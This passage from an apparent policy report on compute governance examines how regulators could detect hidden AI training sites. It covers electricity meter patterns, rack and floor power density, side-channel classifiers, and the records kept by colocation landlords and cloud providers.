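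Suppose the example site's IT load averages 4.5 megawatts during training and 1 megawatt when the servers are idle. A ten-second checkpoint would lower a 15-minute reading by less than 1%, and a one-minute stop would lower it by about 5%. A ten-minute restart would roughly halve the reading. A utility could therefore see the longer interruptions in its ordinary records, but a jammed production line would cause a similar drop.

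The electrical load of training hardly changes from one day to the next. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training, viewed hour by hour, to a large and fairly constant industrial load. The load from public inference varies with user demand, in clear daily and weekly patterns.

Seasons affect the metered load mainly through cooling. If a site's PUE is 1.1 in winter and 1.3 in summer, the meter reading rises by 18% while the servers draw the same power. Newer AI facilities should vary less because they use little power for cooling. Smith and colleagues estimate that American facilities housing AI equipment had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024.

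A site's load also changes sharply when a training run starts and ends. *A Phased Development Framework* describes a steep initial rise followed by high and generally constant demand. The example run lasts 100 days, after which the load drops unless the owner has another job ready. A commercial data center usually fills up gradually as tenants move in, and a factory or hospital rarely goes from almost nothing to full load within a few days. The initial rise would show up even in hourly records, but it is weak evidence of training by itself because a company may also switch on a large inference cluster or crypto mine all at once.

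### Average draw as a share of rated power

A training server should also work harder over the year than an inference server. Smith and colleagues treat a server's average power as a mixture of its power when working and its power when idle. If a working server draws its full rated power, their method reduces to a simple linear formula:

average power ÷ rated power = utilization + (1 − utilization) × idle fraction

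They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Utilization is 80% for training and, by 2030, 20% for inference, because companies install enough inference servers for the busiest hours and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. The formula then gives:

Training: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84

Inference: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36

The example site, with 5 megawatts of rated IT equipment, would average 4.2 megawatts if it trained models and 1.8 megawatts if it served users. This difference is large enough to appear on a monthly electricity bill.

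The assumptions behind this result are quite uncertain. Smith and colleagues say that little measured data supports the utilization figures, which come mostly from conversations with industry experts. Some of those experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% of rated power in data centers that must respond to users quickly. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions.

| Assumptions | Training | Inference |
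| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith and colleagues' main case | 84% | 36% |
| Inference with 30% idle power and 30% utilization | 84% | 51% |
| Inference with 50% idle power and 20% utilization | 84% | 60% |
| Working servers reach only 80% of rated power | 68% | 32% |

The 36% figure for inference may be too low. Smith and colleagues assume that about 35% of AI server power went to training in 2024. Weighting the two main results by that share gives an average of 53% of rated power for all AI servers, below Epoch AI's 60–80% for the AI data centers it tracks. Those sites may do more training than most, but inference servers running above 36% would also explain the gap.

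A verifier can use the ratio only if it knows the rated power of the equipment. An IT load of 1.8 megawatts could come from 3,850 H100s serving users or from about 1,650 used for training. A building's permits may list its transformers and generators, but owners often install more electrical capacity than their servers need. Ordinary servers also have low ratios. If they draw 30% of their rated power when idle, as Smith and colleagues assume, and run at 20% utilization, the formula gives 44%, close to the 41% of installed IT power that German data centers report. A data center that averages 80% of its installed IT power would stand out from most others on the register, if its owner reported both figures correctly.

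### Load factors

For buildings other than data centers, the usual measure of steadiness is the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power over a period. A perfectly flat load has a load factor of 100%. Load factor differs from the share of rated power in use, because a half-empty data center can draw a small but very steady amount of power.

Consider an office that runs at full load for 12 hours on each weekday and at 35% for the rest of the week. Its weekly load factor is:

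(60 hours × 1 + 108 hours × 0.35) ÷ 168 hours ≈ 0.58

The table shows the same calculation for other customers. The schedules are illustrative assumptions and real buildings vary widely, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Customer | Assumed pattern | Weekly load factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office | Full load 12 hours each weekday, 35% otherwise | 58% |
| Batch factory | Two weekday shifts, 25% otherwise | 61% |
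| AI inference for users | 35% utilization by day, 5% at night | 75% |
| Hospital | Full load by day, 70% at night | 85% |
| Ordinary servers | 30% utilization by day, 10% at night | 86% |
| Cold store | Full load by day, 75% at night | 88% |
| Crypto mine | Off for four hours each weekday when prices peak | 88% |
| AI training | Average of 84% of rated power, highest 15-minute reading of 90% | 93% |
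| Continuous factory | Full load except for eight hours of maintenance | 95% |

The peak for training is 90% rather than 100% because every 15-minute reading includes hundreds of short waits. A faster meter would record a higher peak from the same servers, lowering the load factor to about 84%. Load factors are therefore comparable only if the meters take readings over the same interval.

A load factor near 90% would rule out nearly all offices and any factory that closes at night. It would not distinguish training from chemical plants or paper mills, and ordinary variation could erase the small difference between training and a cold-storage warehouse or hospital. Over a full year, summer cooling lowers most of these load factors. A training site whose PUE ranges from 1.1 to 1.3 would have an annual load factor of about 86% at the meter.

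Inference's position in the table is especially doubtful. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives a load factor of 92.28% for a synthetic inference profile from a Berkeley Lab modelling tool, and its training profile varies even less. If inference servers averaged 36% of rated power with a load factor of 92%, they would peak at only 39% of rated power. That would be strange for equipment that companies buy to handle peak demand, so the two figures probably don't describe the same kind of site. A verifier should not count on a strong daily pattern to identify inference until someone publishes measured profiles.

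Crypto mines are easier to tell apart from AI training sites if their owners switch them off when electricity is expensive, such as for a few hours on the hottest or coldest days. AI chips cost far more per megawatt than mining machines, and their owners lose much more by leaving them idle. A load that disappears whenever prices peak is therefore good evidence of a mine. But a mine with a fixed electricity price has no reason to stop, so a load that stays on through price peaks could be either a mine or a training site.

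### What different meters record

Utilities bill large customers using interval meters, which record the total energy used in each 15-minute or hourly period. At one training cycle per second, a 15-minute reading covers 900 cycles. If the example site's IT load alternates between 5 and 3.5 megawatts, with computing taking up two-thirds of each cycle, each reading averages 4.5 megawatts. A cycle cut off at the end of the interval changes that average by less than a kilowatt. Because the meter records only the total for each interval, the swings cannot be recovered from its data.

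*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports the same effect in network traffic between two servers during training. The traffic came in rapid bursts, but the monitor sampled it only every 15 seconds, so the graph showed a flat line at about 2 gigabytes per second.

A meter can follow a cycle only if it takes at least two readings per cycle and does not average each reading over most of the cycle. A waveform recorder meets both conditions because it samples the voltage and current thousands of times per second. Engineers normally use these recorders to diagnose electrical faults.

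| Instrument | Typical interval | What it can show about training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly bill | One month | Total energy, and roughly when a run began and ended |
| Interval meter | 15 minutes to one hour | Flat days and nights, long restarts, the start and end of a run |
| One-minute logger | One minute | Shorter restarts and long exchanges between sites |
| Substation monitoring | A few seconds | Checkpoints and the slowest training cycles |
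| Fast power meter | Half a second or less | The one-second cycle |
| Waveform recorder | Less than a millisecond | The exact shape of each cycle |

Utilities already have the first two kinds of record for most large customers. The faster instruments have to be at the site or on the line that feeds it, because a measurement taken further away combines the site's load with its neighbours'. A regulator could have the utility install one at a suspect building's property line without anyone going inside. It could not do this for thousands of buildings, so the one-second cycle is more useful for checking a short list of suspect buildings than for compiling that list.

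### Tests with access to the servers

Researchers have shown that power data can reveal what a chip is doing, but the most accurate tests rely on measurements made inside the building. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, uses readings that the server's software provides about once a second, including power, temperature and clock speed. They trained a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records totalling over 100 hours. The workloads included 93 kinds of training, 59 of them disguised as something else, 40 kinds of inference, and 19 programs unrelated to AI.

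*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 98.2% for that classifier, but only 42.6% on its hardest disguised case. The paper also notes that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so a verifier cannot rely on them alone.

In one test, a probe of the kind a verifier would own was clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times per second. The test produced 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. When training was disguised, a classifier trained on other disguises caught at least 99% of it in three cases out of four. In the fourth it caught 48–88%, and the rate rose after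 a rule was added to detect the brief power dip when the chip updates the model.

This accuracy is little evidence of what a meter at the property line could detect. The probe does not register changes slower than 34 hertz, so it could not have recorded the one-second cycle. It picked up much faster patterns within each training step, which the power supplies and the combined load of thousands of chips would probably blur beyond recognition at the meter. The test also used a single chip, which never has to wait for others. Gargiulo and Kulp say that deploying such a probe would require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. At an undeclared site, an inspector would therefore have to find the chips before attaching a probe.

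### A test with only an outside meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* is the closest match to a verifier's situation because it tests what a meter outside the operator's control could detect, though only on simulated power data. The method splits a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong the load's rhythm is in each frame at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then searches for a strong rhythm that persists from frame to frame and changes frequency only slowly, a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. If the rhythm is stronger than in 99% of simulated inference recordings, the load is classified as training.

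The test that follows drift in the training rhythm detected at least 96% of training runs at that 1% false positive rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately, as it does when hardware slows down.

The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading per second and to 32% with averaging over a full second. An ordinary interval meter averages over at least 15 minutes, which is at least 1,800 times too long.

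A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so at a 1% false positive rate, a site with no large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence over the whole day prevents most of them. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. Some deliberately disguised runs go undetected, though the method still caught 87% of them within a day in the hardest case.

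It is unclear how well these results would transfer to real buildings. The researchers based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they built the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real data. They also used the inference simulation to set the alarm threshold, so the false positive rate holds only if real inference behaves like the simulation.

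Measured data suggest that the power draw of some inference varies on the same timescale as that of training. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) analysed five recordings of real AI workloads. The power draw of inference for live users varied mostly over 10 to 100 seconds or longer, which supports using a meter to distinguish it from training. But offline inference, which works through a stored batch of requests, varied mostly over 1 to 10 seconds, as training did. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* lists offline inference and requests that arrive at regular intervals as possible sources of false alarms. The same paper also found that one chip's own power controls produced a rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz.

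A larger limitation for a search is that the test compared training only with inference, and included no factories, hospitals, cold stores or crypto mines. Many of these should be easy to tell apart from training, because hundreds of unrelated motors, or mining chips that work independently, don't raise and lower their power draw together. A factory with a large press or pump that repeats about once a second might be mistaken for training. Nobody can give a false positive rate for ordinary buildings until someone records such sites with a fast meter.

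### Dips at distant sites

Low-communication training changes the slow part of the load signature more than the fast part. The 3,850 chips inside each site still wait for one another at every step, so the one-second cycle remains. Each site runs through its steps at its own pace, so the sites share only the exchange of results, not the one-second cycle. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a version in which two servers exchanged results only every 500 steps, and the traffic between them fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one step per second, exchanges would occur about every eight minutes.

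The Covenant-72B run alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of exchange. If the example sites followed this schedule and their chips were idle during each exchange, the IT load at each site would fall from 4.5 megawatts to 1 megawatt for 70 seconds, roughly every 21 minutes. A one-minute logger would record these drops clearly. Even a 15-minute meter would read about 6% lower for any interval that contained a full exchange. This kind of dispersed run could therefore be easier to notice on slow meters than training in a single building.

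The pauses might also link the sites to one another, because on this schedule all 26 would pause at the same moments, 68 times a day. Suppose an unrelated data center has 20 similar dips a day at random times. About two of the 68 pauses would fall within a minute of one of its dips, whereas nearly all of them would match between two sites in the same run. A utility could in principle compare the power records of all its large customers this way and find a group of sites that it could not identify from any single record.

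No published work appears to have tested for such simultaneous dips, so they remain an inference. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) studies the grid with a model that assumes several data centers switch between computing and waiting at the same moment. Choukse and colleagues mention jobs that span several data centers on one grid, but do not compare the sites' power records.

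Power dips at unrelated sites can also coincide. Many companies schedule backups on the hour, factories in one region change shifts together, and a lightning strike can briefly disconnect equipment at dozens of sites at once. A comparison would have to discount all of these. It would also need accurately timed records from every utility involved, and under a treaty the sites could be in several countries. Some training methods also produce no shared pause. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods, in which chips do not wait for one another, avoid synchronized swings but somewhat reduce the quality of training.

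## Power per rack and per square metre as evidence of AI hardware

A verifier can learn more from a building's electricity use by comparing it with the space the load occupies. The newest AI servers draw more than ten times as much power per rack as ordinary ones, and data centers draw dozens of times as much per square metre as offices or hospitals. A verifier needs access to the equipment to measure power per rack, but can calculate power per square metre from a meter reading and the building's floor area. Power per square metre is much less specific evidence of AI hardware.

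### What a dense rack demands of a building

Short copper links between AI chips are cheaper and use less power than long optical ones, so manufacturers put as many chips as they can into one rack. Lenovo rates its version of Nvidia's current 72-chip rack, the GB300 NVL72, at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. A typical American house can draw at most about 48 kilowatts, so each rack needs nearly as much as three houses at their maximum. The next generation needs heavier wiring. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a copper bar that can carry 5,000 amps at 54 volts, or 270 kilowatts, in a rack that covers 0.72 square metres of floor.

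Air cannot easily remove that much heat. A rack giving off 135 kilowatts would need about 7.5 cubic metres of air per second, or about two litres of water per second, if the air or water warmed by 15°C. The newest racks therefore pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. In Lenovo's rack, the liquid removes about 90% of the heat. Air removes the other 13.5 kilowatts, which is more than an ordinary rack gives off in total, so the room still needs strong air conditioning as well as water pipes.

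NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks are entirely liquid-cooled. The company says the water can enter at 45°C, which is warm enough for outdoor radiators with fans to cool it without chillers. An analyst who searched satellite images only for chillers could miss such a site, although the radiators would still be outside.

Weight is a smaller obstacle. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* recommends a floor that can support 21 kilonewtons per square metre, which it calculates by dividing a 1,360-kilogram rack by its footprint. Introl, which sells installation services, notes that Nvidia publishes no official figure. American building codes typically require about 2.4 kilonewtons per square metre for offices and 6 for light storage. Spread over the rack's footprint and its share of the aisles, about 3 square metres in all, the load is 4.4 kilonewtons per square metre. That is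 too much for many upper office floors without reinforcement, but a warehouse's concrete slab would usually support it.

### Rack densities in 2026

The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 800 data center owners and operators for the most common rack density in each facility. The average answer was just over 11 kilowatts per rack, up from 9 a year earlier, but a few very dense facilities account for most of the rise. Without them the average is 7.8 kilowatts, and the most common answer is still 4 to 5.

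The table uses figures from Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), which draws on the same survey.

| Power per rack | Share of facilities where this is typical | Share where this is the highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10 kW | 69% | 25% |
| 10–19 kW | 20% | 36% |
| 20–49 kW | 8% | 26% |
| 50 kW or more | 3% | 13% |

Finding a few racks above 50 kilowatts is therefore much weaker evidence than finding a building full of them. If these shares held for the roughly 3,000 data centers worldwide between 1 and 20 megawatts, about 400 would have at least one such rack, but only about 90 would have mostly such racks. These counts are very rough because the respondents are not a random sample and the densest facilities may mostly be larger than 20 megawatts.

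Another survey gives a much higher average. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* reports that respondents to a survey by AFCOM, a professional association for data center managers, averaged 27 kilowatts per rack in 2026, up from 16 in 2025. The two surveys reach different people and may define density differently. A few AI sites can also raise an average substantially, so a verifier should pay more attention to the distribution than to either average.

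### Five megawatts, counted in racks

A site with 5 megawatts of IT load needs 625 ordinary racks at 8 kilowatts each, but only about 38 dense racks at 130 kilowatts each. At 3 square metres per rack, including aisles, the ordinary racks need 1,875 square metres and the dense ones about 115.

The 38 racks would not stand alone, however. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a standard unit with eight racks of AI chips and 12 management racks. If the management racks draw 10 kilowatts each (an assumption) and the others draw 130, the average is 58 kilowatts:

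(8 × 130 + 12 × 10) ÷ 20 = 58 kilowatts

Five megawatts would then fill 86 racks on about 260 square metres, the size of a tennis court.

The 26-site example uses H100s, which come in eight-chip servers. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, each server draws about 10.4 kilowatts. The number of racks depends on how many servers each rack holds.

| Equipment | Average power per rack | Racks for 5 MW | Hall area |
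| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary servers | 8 kW | 625 | 1,875 m² |
| H100 servers, one per rack | 10.4 kW | 481 | 1,440 m² |
| H100 servers, four per rack | 42 kW | 120 | 360 m² |
| 130 kW racks with management racks | 58 kW | 86 | 260 m² |
| 130 kW racks alone | 130 kW | 38 | 115 m² |

An office the size of a tennis court averages about 5 kilowatts, and a warehouse of that size about 2. An ordinary data hall of the same size would draw about 700 kilowatts. A dense data hall would use about seven times as much power as the ordinary one and 1,000 times as much as the office.

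Power per square metre differs less between ordinary servers and dense racks when a verifier can measure only the whole building. Transformers, batteries, switchgear and pumps take up space roughly in proportion to the power they handle, however few racks they serve. Suppose a 5-megawatt site needs 1,875 square metres for this equipment, the same area as a hall of ordinary servers. The building would then cover 3,750 square metres with ordinary servers and about 2,135 with dense racks. At a metered load of 6.5 megawatts, it would draw 1.7 kilowatts per square metre with ordinary servers and 3.0 with dense racks, which is less than a twofold difference, compared with sevenfold inside the hall.

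### Dividing the meter reading by the floor area

The best public benchmark for whole buildings comes from *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), which covers the electrical capacity and floor area of 403 hyperscale data centers that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. The median was 1.56 kilowatts per square metre, and the middle half ranged from 1.11 to 2.14. The building with ordinary servers would be close to the median, and the one with dense racks would be in the top quarter but not extraordinary.

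These figures are for capacity, whereas a meter measures the power a site actually draws. Guidi and colleagues estimate that the sites draw between 48% and 70% of their capacity on average, which lowers the median from 1.56 to between 0.75 and 1.1 kilowatts per square metre. A verifier who compared metered averages with the capacity median would wrongly conclude that most data centers used unusually little power for their floor area.

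Floor area is also hard to measure accurately. Guidi and colleagues took some of their areas from building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a public map. An outline gives the area of only one storey, so a three-storey data center can appear three times as power-dense as it is. When they tested a model that predicted capacity from floor area, climate and region, its average error was about 10 megawatts, twice the IT load of one example site. Some of that error probably arises because companies build data centers to very different power densities.

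Judging from the survey, colocation buildings probably have similar densities. If each rack draws 7.8 kilowatts and takes up 3 square metres, a full hall has 2.6 kilowatts of IT load per square metre. If the hall takes up half the building and the PUE is 1.52, the survey average, the whole building can draw about 2 kilowatts per square metre. If it used 41% of its capacity, as German data centers do, it would draw about 0.8 kilowatts per square metre on average.

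The next table compares these estimates with figures for other buildings. Those for offices, warehouses, hospitals and cold stores are converted from the typical yearly use given earlier. The factory figure is a very rough American average.

| Building | Average draw per m² | Floor area that would average 6.5 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 7 W | 880,000 m² |
| Office | 18 W | 350,000 m² |
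| Cold store | 31 W | 210,000 m² |
| Hospital | 36 W | 180,000 m² |
| Factory | 100 W | 65,000 m² |
| Colocation data center | 800 W | 8,000 m² |
| Hyperscale data center | 900 W | 7,200 m² |

Floor area would help distinguish a small training site from other large power users, even if its power record blended in with those of hospitals and hotels, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect. A hospital that averaged 6.5 megawatts would have about 180,000 square metres of floor, at least 45 times as much as the training site. A regulator with utility and property-tax records could rule out nearly all hospitals, offices and university campuses by dividing each customer's power use by its floor area. A foreign verifier could estimate the floor area from satellite images but would still need the power record.

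### Large buildings and shared ones

Putting the same load in a larger building lowers the power per square metre, but usually not enough to make the building look ordinary. The 100,000-square-foot warehouse with a 6-megawatt connection has about 9,300 square metres of floor, so its capacity is 0.65 kilowatts per square metre. That is below the range for the middle half of hyperscale data centers, but still far above that of an ordinary warehouse. Adding 6.5 megawatts to an office building would double its normal power per square metre even if it had about 350,000 square metres of floor, which is more than the Empire State Building has.

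A colocation building conceals the difference much better because its normal power density is already high. Its electrical supply limits the total power its tenants can draw, and that limit is the same whether 5 megawatts of it goes to one tenant's 86 dense racks or to 625 ordinary racks. The building's power per square metre, measured at the property line, would look the same in both cases.

The landlord would notice the dense tenant, though, because there would be no power left to sell for about 1,600 square metres of floor. The tenant might also ask for water pipes that other tenants do not need. Landlords commonly meter each tenant's circuits for billing, so they can calculate power per rack without opening a cabinet. An inspector could make the same calculation in an afternoon. The landlord would not necessarily have to report what it sees.

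### Crypto mines and energy-intensive factories

Crypto mining containers can use more power per square metre than AI data halls. A 12-metre shipping container has about 30 square metres of floor and can hold very roughly a megawatt of mining machines. That is about 33 kilowatts per square metre, compared with 19 for the AI hall in the example, including its management racks. Miners usually leave space between containers for air to circulate. If each container takes up ten times its own area, the whole mine uses about 3.3 kilowatts per square metre, close to the 3.0 estimated for the AI building.

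Power per square metre therefore cannot distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI site. Someone who looked inside could tell them apart almost immediately, because mining machines are small boxes with one or two large fans and need very little networking.

Power per square metre also varies widely among factories. A foundry with 5 megawatts of electric furnaces in a 5,000-square-metre building draws a kilowatt per square metre while melting metal, about as much as a data center. Chip factories and plants that use electrolysis can have similar power densities. Most of the American factories in the reference population probably use far less, so the test would still shorten the list considerably. The foundries left on it are easy to rule out by other means, such as their deliveries of scrap metal.

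### Accelerators, but not necessarily training

A room full of 130-kilowatt racks almost certainly contains accelerators (chips designed for AI and similar calculations) or a scientific supercomputer. At lower densities, this is much less certain. When Donnellan and colleagues asked which applications were responsible for the densest racks in each facility, 59% of respondents named enterprise software such as databases, 27% named high-performance computing, and 21% each named AI training and AI inference. Enterprise software was the most common answer below 50 kilowatts per rack, while high-performance computing and AI training were the most common above it.

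Even given that last result, a dense rack is not good evidence of training. Lenovo sells the GB300 rack for both training and inference, and an owner can switch between them without moving equipment. Smith and colleagues assume that training will account for about 20% of AI server power in 2030, with inference using the rest. Changes in load over time may distinguish training from inference.

Low power per rack is not evidence against AI hardware, either. A rack holding a single H100 server draws about 10.4 kilowatts, and Donnellan and colleagues expect racks of new conventional servers to converge on about 10. An inspector with only a circuit meter would get nearly the same reading from either rack. Many older data halls cannot cool more than one or two H100 servers per rack, so sparse AI racks are common even when no one is trying to hide them. A threshold of 30 kilowatts per rack would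 flag a site with four H100 servers per rack but miss one with two.

The limitation will outlast the H100. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server holds eight newer chips, is cooled by fans and weighs 168 kilograms, so a customer can install it without buying a whole liquid-cooled rack. Smith and colleagues also expect manufacturers to keep shipping some eight-chip servers with older chips until 2030.

Many of the chips sold before any tracking began are H100s or similar chips that work in ordinary racks. Power density is therefore least reliable for detecting the hardware that a verifier is most likely to have lost track of. An inspector would have to look at the servers themselves.

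### More dense racks with ordinary owners

Dense racks are also becoming a weaker sign that something is wrong, because more legitimate owners have them. In the Uptime Institute's survey, 24% of respondents had at least some racks of 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19% a year earlier. In the previous 12 months, 52% had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment, and 70% planned to in the next 12. These plans include equipment for databases and other conventional software, so they do not measure AI growth alone.

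Shipments give a clearer picture of the AI hardware. Smith and colleagues report that servers in rack-scale systems, such as Nvidia's 72-chip racks, made up just over 4% of servers shipped in 2025, and project that this share will reach nearly 17% by 2030. These systems mostly go to large sites, but smaller buyers can order them too. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers a complete unit of 1,152 Vera Rubin chips, in 16 racks of 72, for each 5 megawatts of power. A company that bought one for inference could end up with a site very much like those in the example.

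Power density is becoming a better way to tell the newest AI hardware from conventional servers. TechRadar's *Got a spare USD50,000?* reports that cooling demand per rack rose 20% from Nvidia's GB200 to its GB300 and will rise another 17% with Vera Rubin. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* describes plans for racks that draw up to 600 kilowatts. Power per conventional rack is growing far more slowly. The survey's average, excluding the densest facilities, rose from 7.5 to 7.8 kilowatts in the past year.

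High power density is more useful as evidence if owners must register large AI clusters. An inspector who finds 38 racks of 130 kilowatts each then only needs to check the register, because the owner could not pass them off as ordinary servers. Without a registration requirement, a dense room is evidence only that the owner bought modern equipment.

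## What colocation operators know about their tenants

A colocation building can hide a 5-megawatt training site from a meter at the property line, but not from the landlord who sells the site its power and cooling. Landlords keep detailed records for billing and security, so a regulator with access to them might find a tenant that outside measurements would miss. However, landlords know little about what their tenants' servers are doing and sometimes don't know who is using them.

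### Racks, cages and whole halls

Retail colocation customers rent anything from a single rack to a cage, a fenced-off part of a room shared with other tenants. Most draw between a few kilowatts and a few hundred kilowatts. The landlord runs the room and often employs technicians who restart a customer's server on request.

In wholesale colocation, one tenant leases a whole hall or building and draws between several hundred kilowatts and tens of megawatts. The tenant usually installs its own racks and may bring its own guards and technicians.

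Each site in the 26-site example would almost certainly need a wholesale lease, because its 3,850 H100s would fill at least 120 racks at four servers per rack. Wholesale leases commonly last five years or more, and the landlord has to recover the cost of the hall over that time. It therefore usually asks for the tenant's accounts or a parent company's guarantee, and so usually knows more about the tenant than a utility knows about a customer.

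The table shows what each kind of landlord normally knows, compared with a cloud provider, which owns the servers and rents out their use. Contracts vary considerably.

| Information | Retail landlord | Wholesale landlord | Cloud provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying customer | Yes | Yes, usually with financial checks | Yes |
| Power | Contracted and often metered by circuit | Contracted and metered for the hall | Often measured for each server |
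| Cooling demand | For the room | For the hall | For its own equipment |
| Equipment | Deliveries, and racks on view in the room | Deliveries at the loading dock | Owns it |
| Visitors | Logs each one | Logs entry to the building; the tenant may control the hall | Customers rarely visit |
| Network | Cables to carriers and other tenants | Cables and carriers entering the hall | Volume and timing of traffic |
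| How busy the chips are | No | No | Usually |
| Code and data | No | No | Not normally |

### What the landlord's records can show

The landlord's power record is better evidence than the utility's because it covers one tenant and usually leaves out cooling, so the verifier doesn't have to guess the PUE. If the tenant's servers are H100s running at full power, a reading of 5 megawatts on its circuits means about 3,850 chips.

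The landlord also knows how much power the tenant has contracted for. A training site that draws 4.2 megawatts on average would use 84% of a 5-megawatt contract, which is unusually high, but only 53% of an 8-megawatt contract that left room to expand.

Colocation operators get early notice of the densest equipment through its cooling requirements. According to the European Commission's technical report, operators design their central cooling for the most demanding customer and often struggle to change it later because of long contracts. A tenant that wants liquid-cooled racks therefore has to ask for them well in advance, but one with air-cooled H100 servers may not need anything unusual.

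The site's roughly 480 servers would weigh about 60 tonnes and arrive on pallets at the loading dock, where the landlord's staff may see the labels. Access logs record how many people come and how often. A hall drawing 5 megawatts would not stand out for having few visitors, since most data halls are nearly empty of people.

Landlords also install and charge for cross-connections, the cables that link a tenant's equipment to a telecoms carrier or another tenant. They know how many there are and where each one ends. Unless the landlord also sells the internet service, only the carrier and the tenant know how much data passes through the cables. All 26 sites in the example would need an outside connection, but almost every other tenant needs one too.

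### What the landlord cannot see

The tenant owns the servers and controls their software, so the operator normally has no access to the code or data. Its staff who enter the hall can recognise racks of AI hardware but can't see what the chips are doing.

The paying customer may not be the user, either. A neocloud might lease the hall, fill it with AI chips and rent them to a reseller, whose own customer trains the model. The landlord would have accurate records about the neocloud but might never learn who the other two companies are. If different companies sign the leases for the 26 sites, no landlord will be able to connect the sites from its own customer list.

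### Cloud providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud companies and other compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what large customers are doing, and restrict customers who break the rules. They already collect much of the information they would need, because they use it to bill customers and maintain their equipment.

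A bill shows how many chips a customer had and for how long. Multiplying the two by the chips' speed gives an upper limit on the computing the customer could have used to train a model. Heim and colleagues consider these billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Six providers, large and small, told the researchers in interviews that they often also collect data on how busy the chips are and how servers communicate.

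A provider could use this data to distinguish training from other work. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They also cite classifiers that used only power draw. They caution that researchers mostly generated the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

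Heim and colleagues expect certain features to identify training, but some of these would change if a run were spread across several sites. For example, they list limited communication with outside networks as a sign of large-scale training, so a classifier that relied on it could miss sites that exchange updates with one another. But providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and Heim and colleagues suggest using its amount and timing to check whether computers elsewhere took part.

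They recognise that a customer could split a training run among several providers, and compare this to breaking up a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. They argue that this would be difficult because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the reporting limit for computing is just above what today's models use, a customer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one.

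The example run would need only three providers. It uses about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, or 10^25 at each of its 26 sites. Under a limit of 10^26, a customer could rent nine sites from each of two providers and eight from a third, and no provider would see more than 9 × 10^25 operations. The ten-provider argument therefore doesn't apply to a run that is only a few times over the limit.

Heim and colleagues say a single provider can fairly easily detect a training run split among its own data centers. Transformer suggests a government programme in which providers compare records to catch customers who split their training among several companies.

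### From cloud providers to landlords

Heim and colleagues do not assess colocation landlords, who have much less access to the equipment than cloud providers and normally control neither the servers nor the network between them. They do describe an intermediate case, "bare metal" cloud service, in which the provider owns the server and controls the network but leaves all the software to the customer.

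Colocation operators meter their tenants' power use for billing, and a tenant would find it hard to falsify the readings without the operator's help. The readings can be used to estimate how much computing a tenant could do, but the operator has to find out which chips the tenant uses.

Colocation operators could do only some kinds of verification. A landlord could ask a large tenant to declare its equipment and purpose, then check whether the power readings are consistent with the declaration. Meters read every minute could also show restarts and the longer pauses in a training run spread across several sites.

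Landlords can also enforce rules, but only crudely. A landlord can switch off a hall, which would also stop any lawful work on the same servers, whereas a cloud company can suspend one account or reduce the number of chips available to it.

The largest difference between colocation operators and large cloud companies is their number. About a dozen companies own enough computing for frontier models, whereas Britain's planned law alone would cover 64 colocation operators. Sharing records among colocation operators would therefore take much more work than sharing them among large cloud companies.

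### What the European register could not collect

The European register gives some evidence of what landlords know. About a third of the EU's estimated data centers reported in its first round, and 54% of those were colocation sites. The European Commission's technical report gives several reasons why other colocation operators withheld data. Tenants control their servers' data, and confidentiality clauses may prevent the landlord from sharing it without permission. Some landlords also lack consistent measurements for all their tenants, or a combined figure for the whole building.

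The register collects the computing capacity of servers and the capacity of storage equipment. Colocation operators found these figures particularly difficult to supply because they don't own the machines. EU rules let them submit estimates in the first two reporting rounds, and operators have suggested dropping some customer-related figures.

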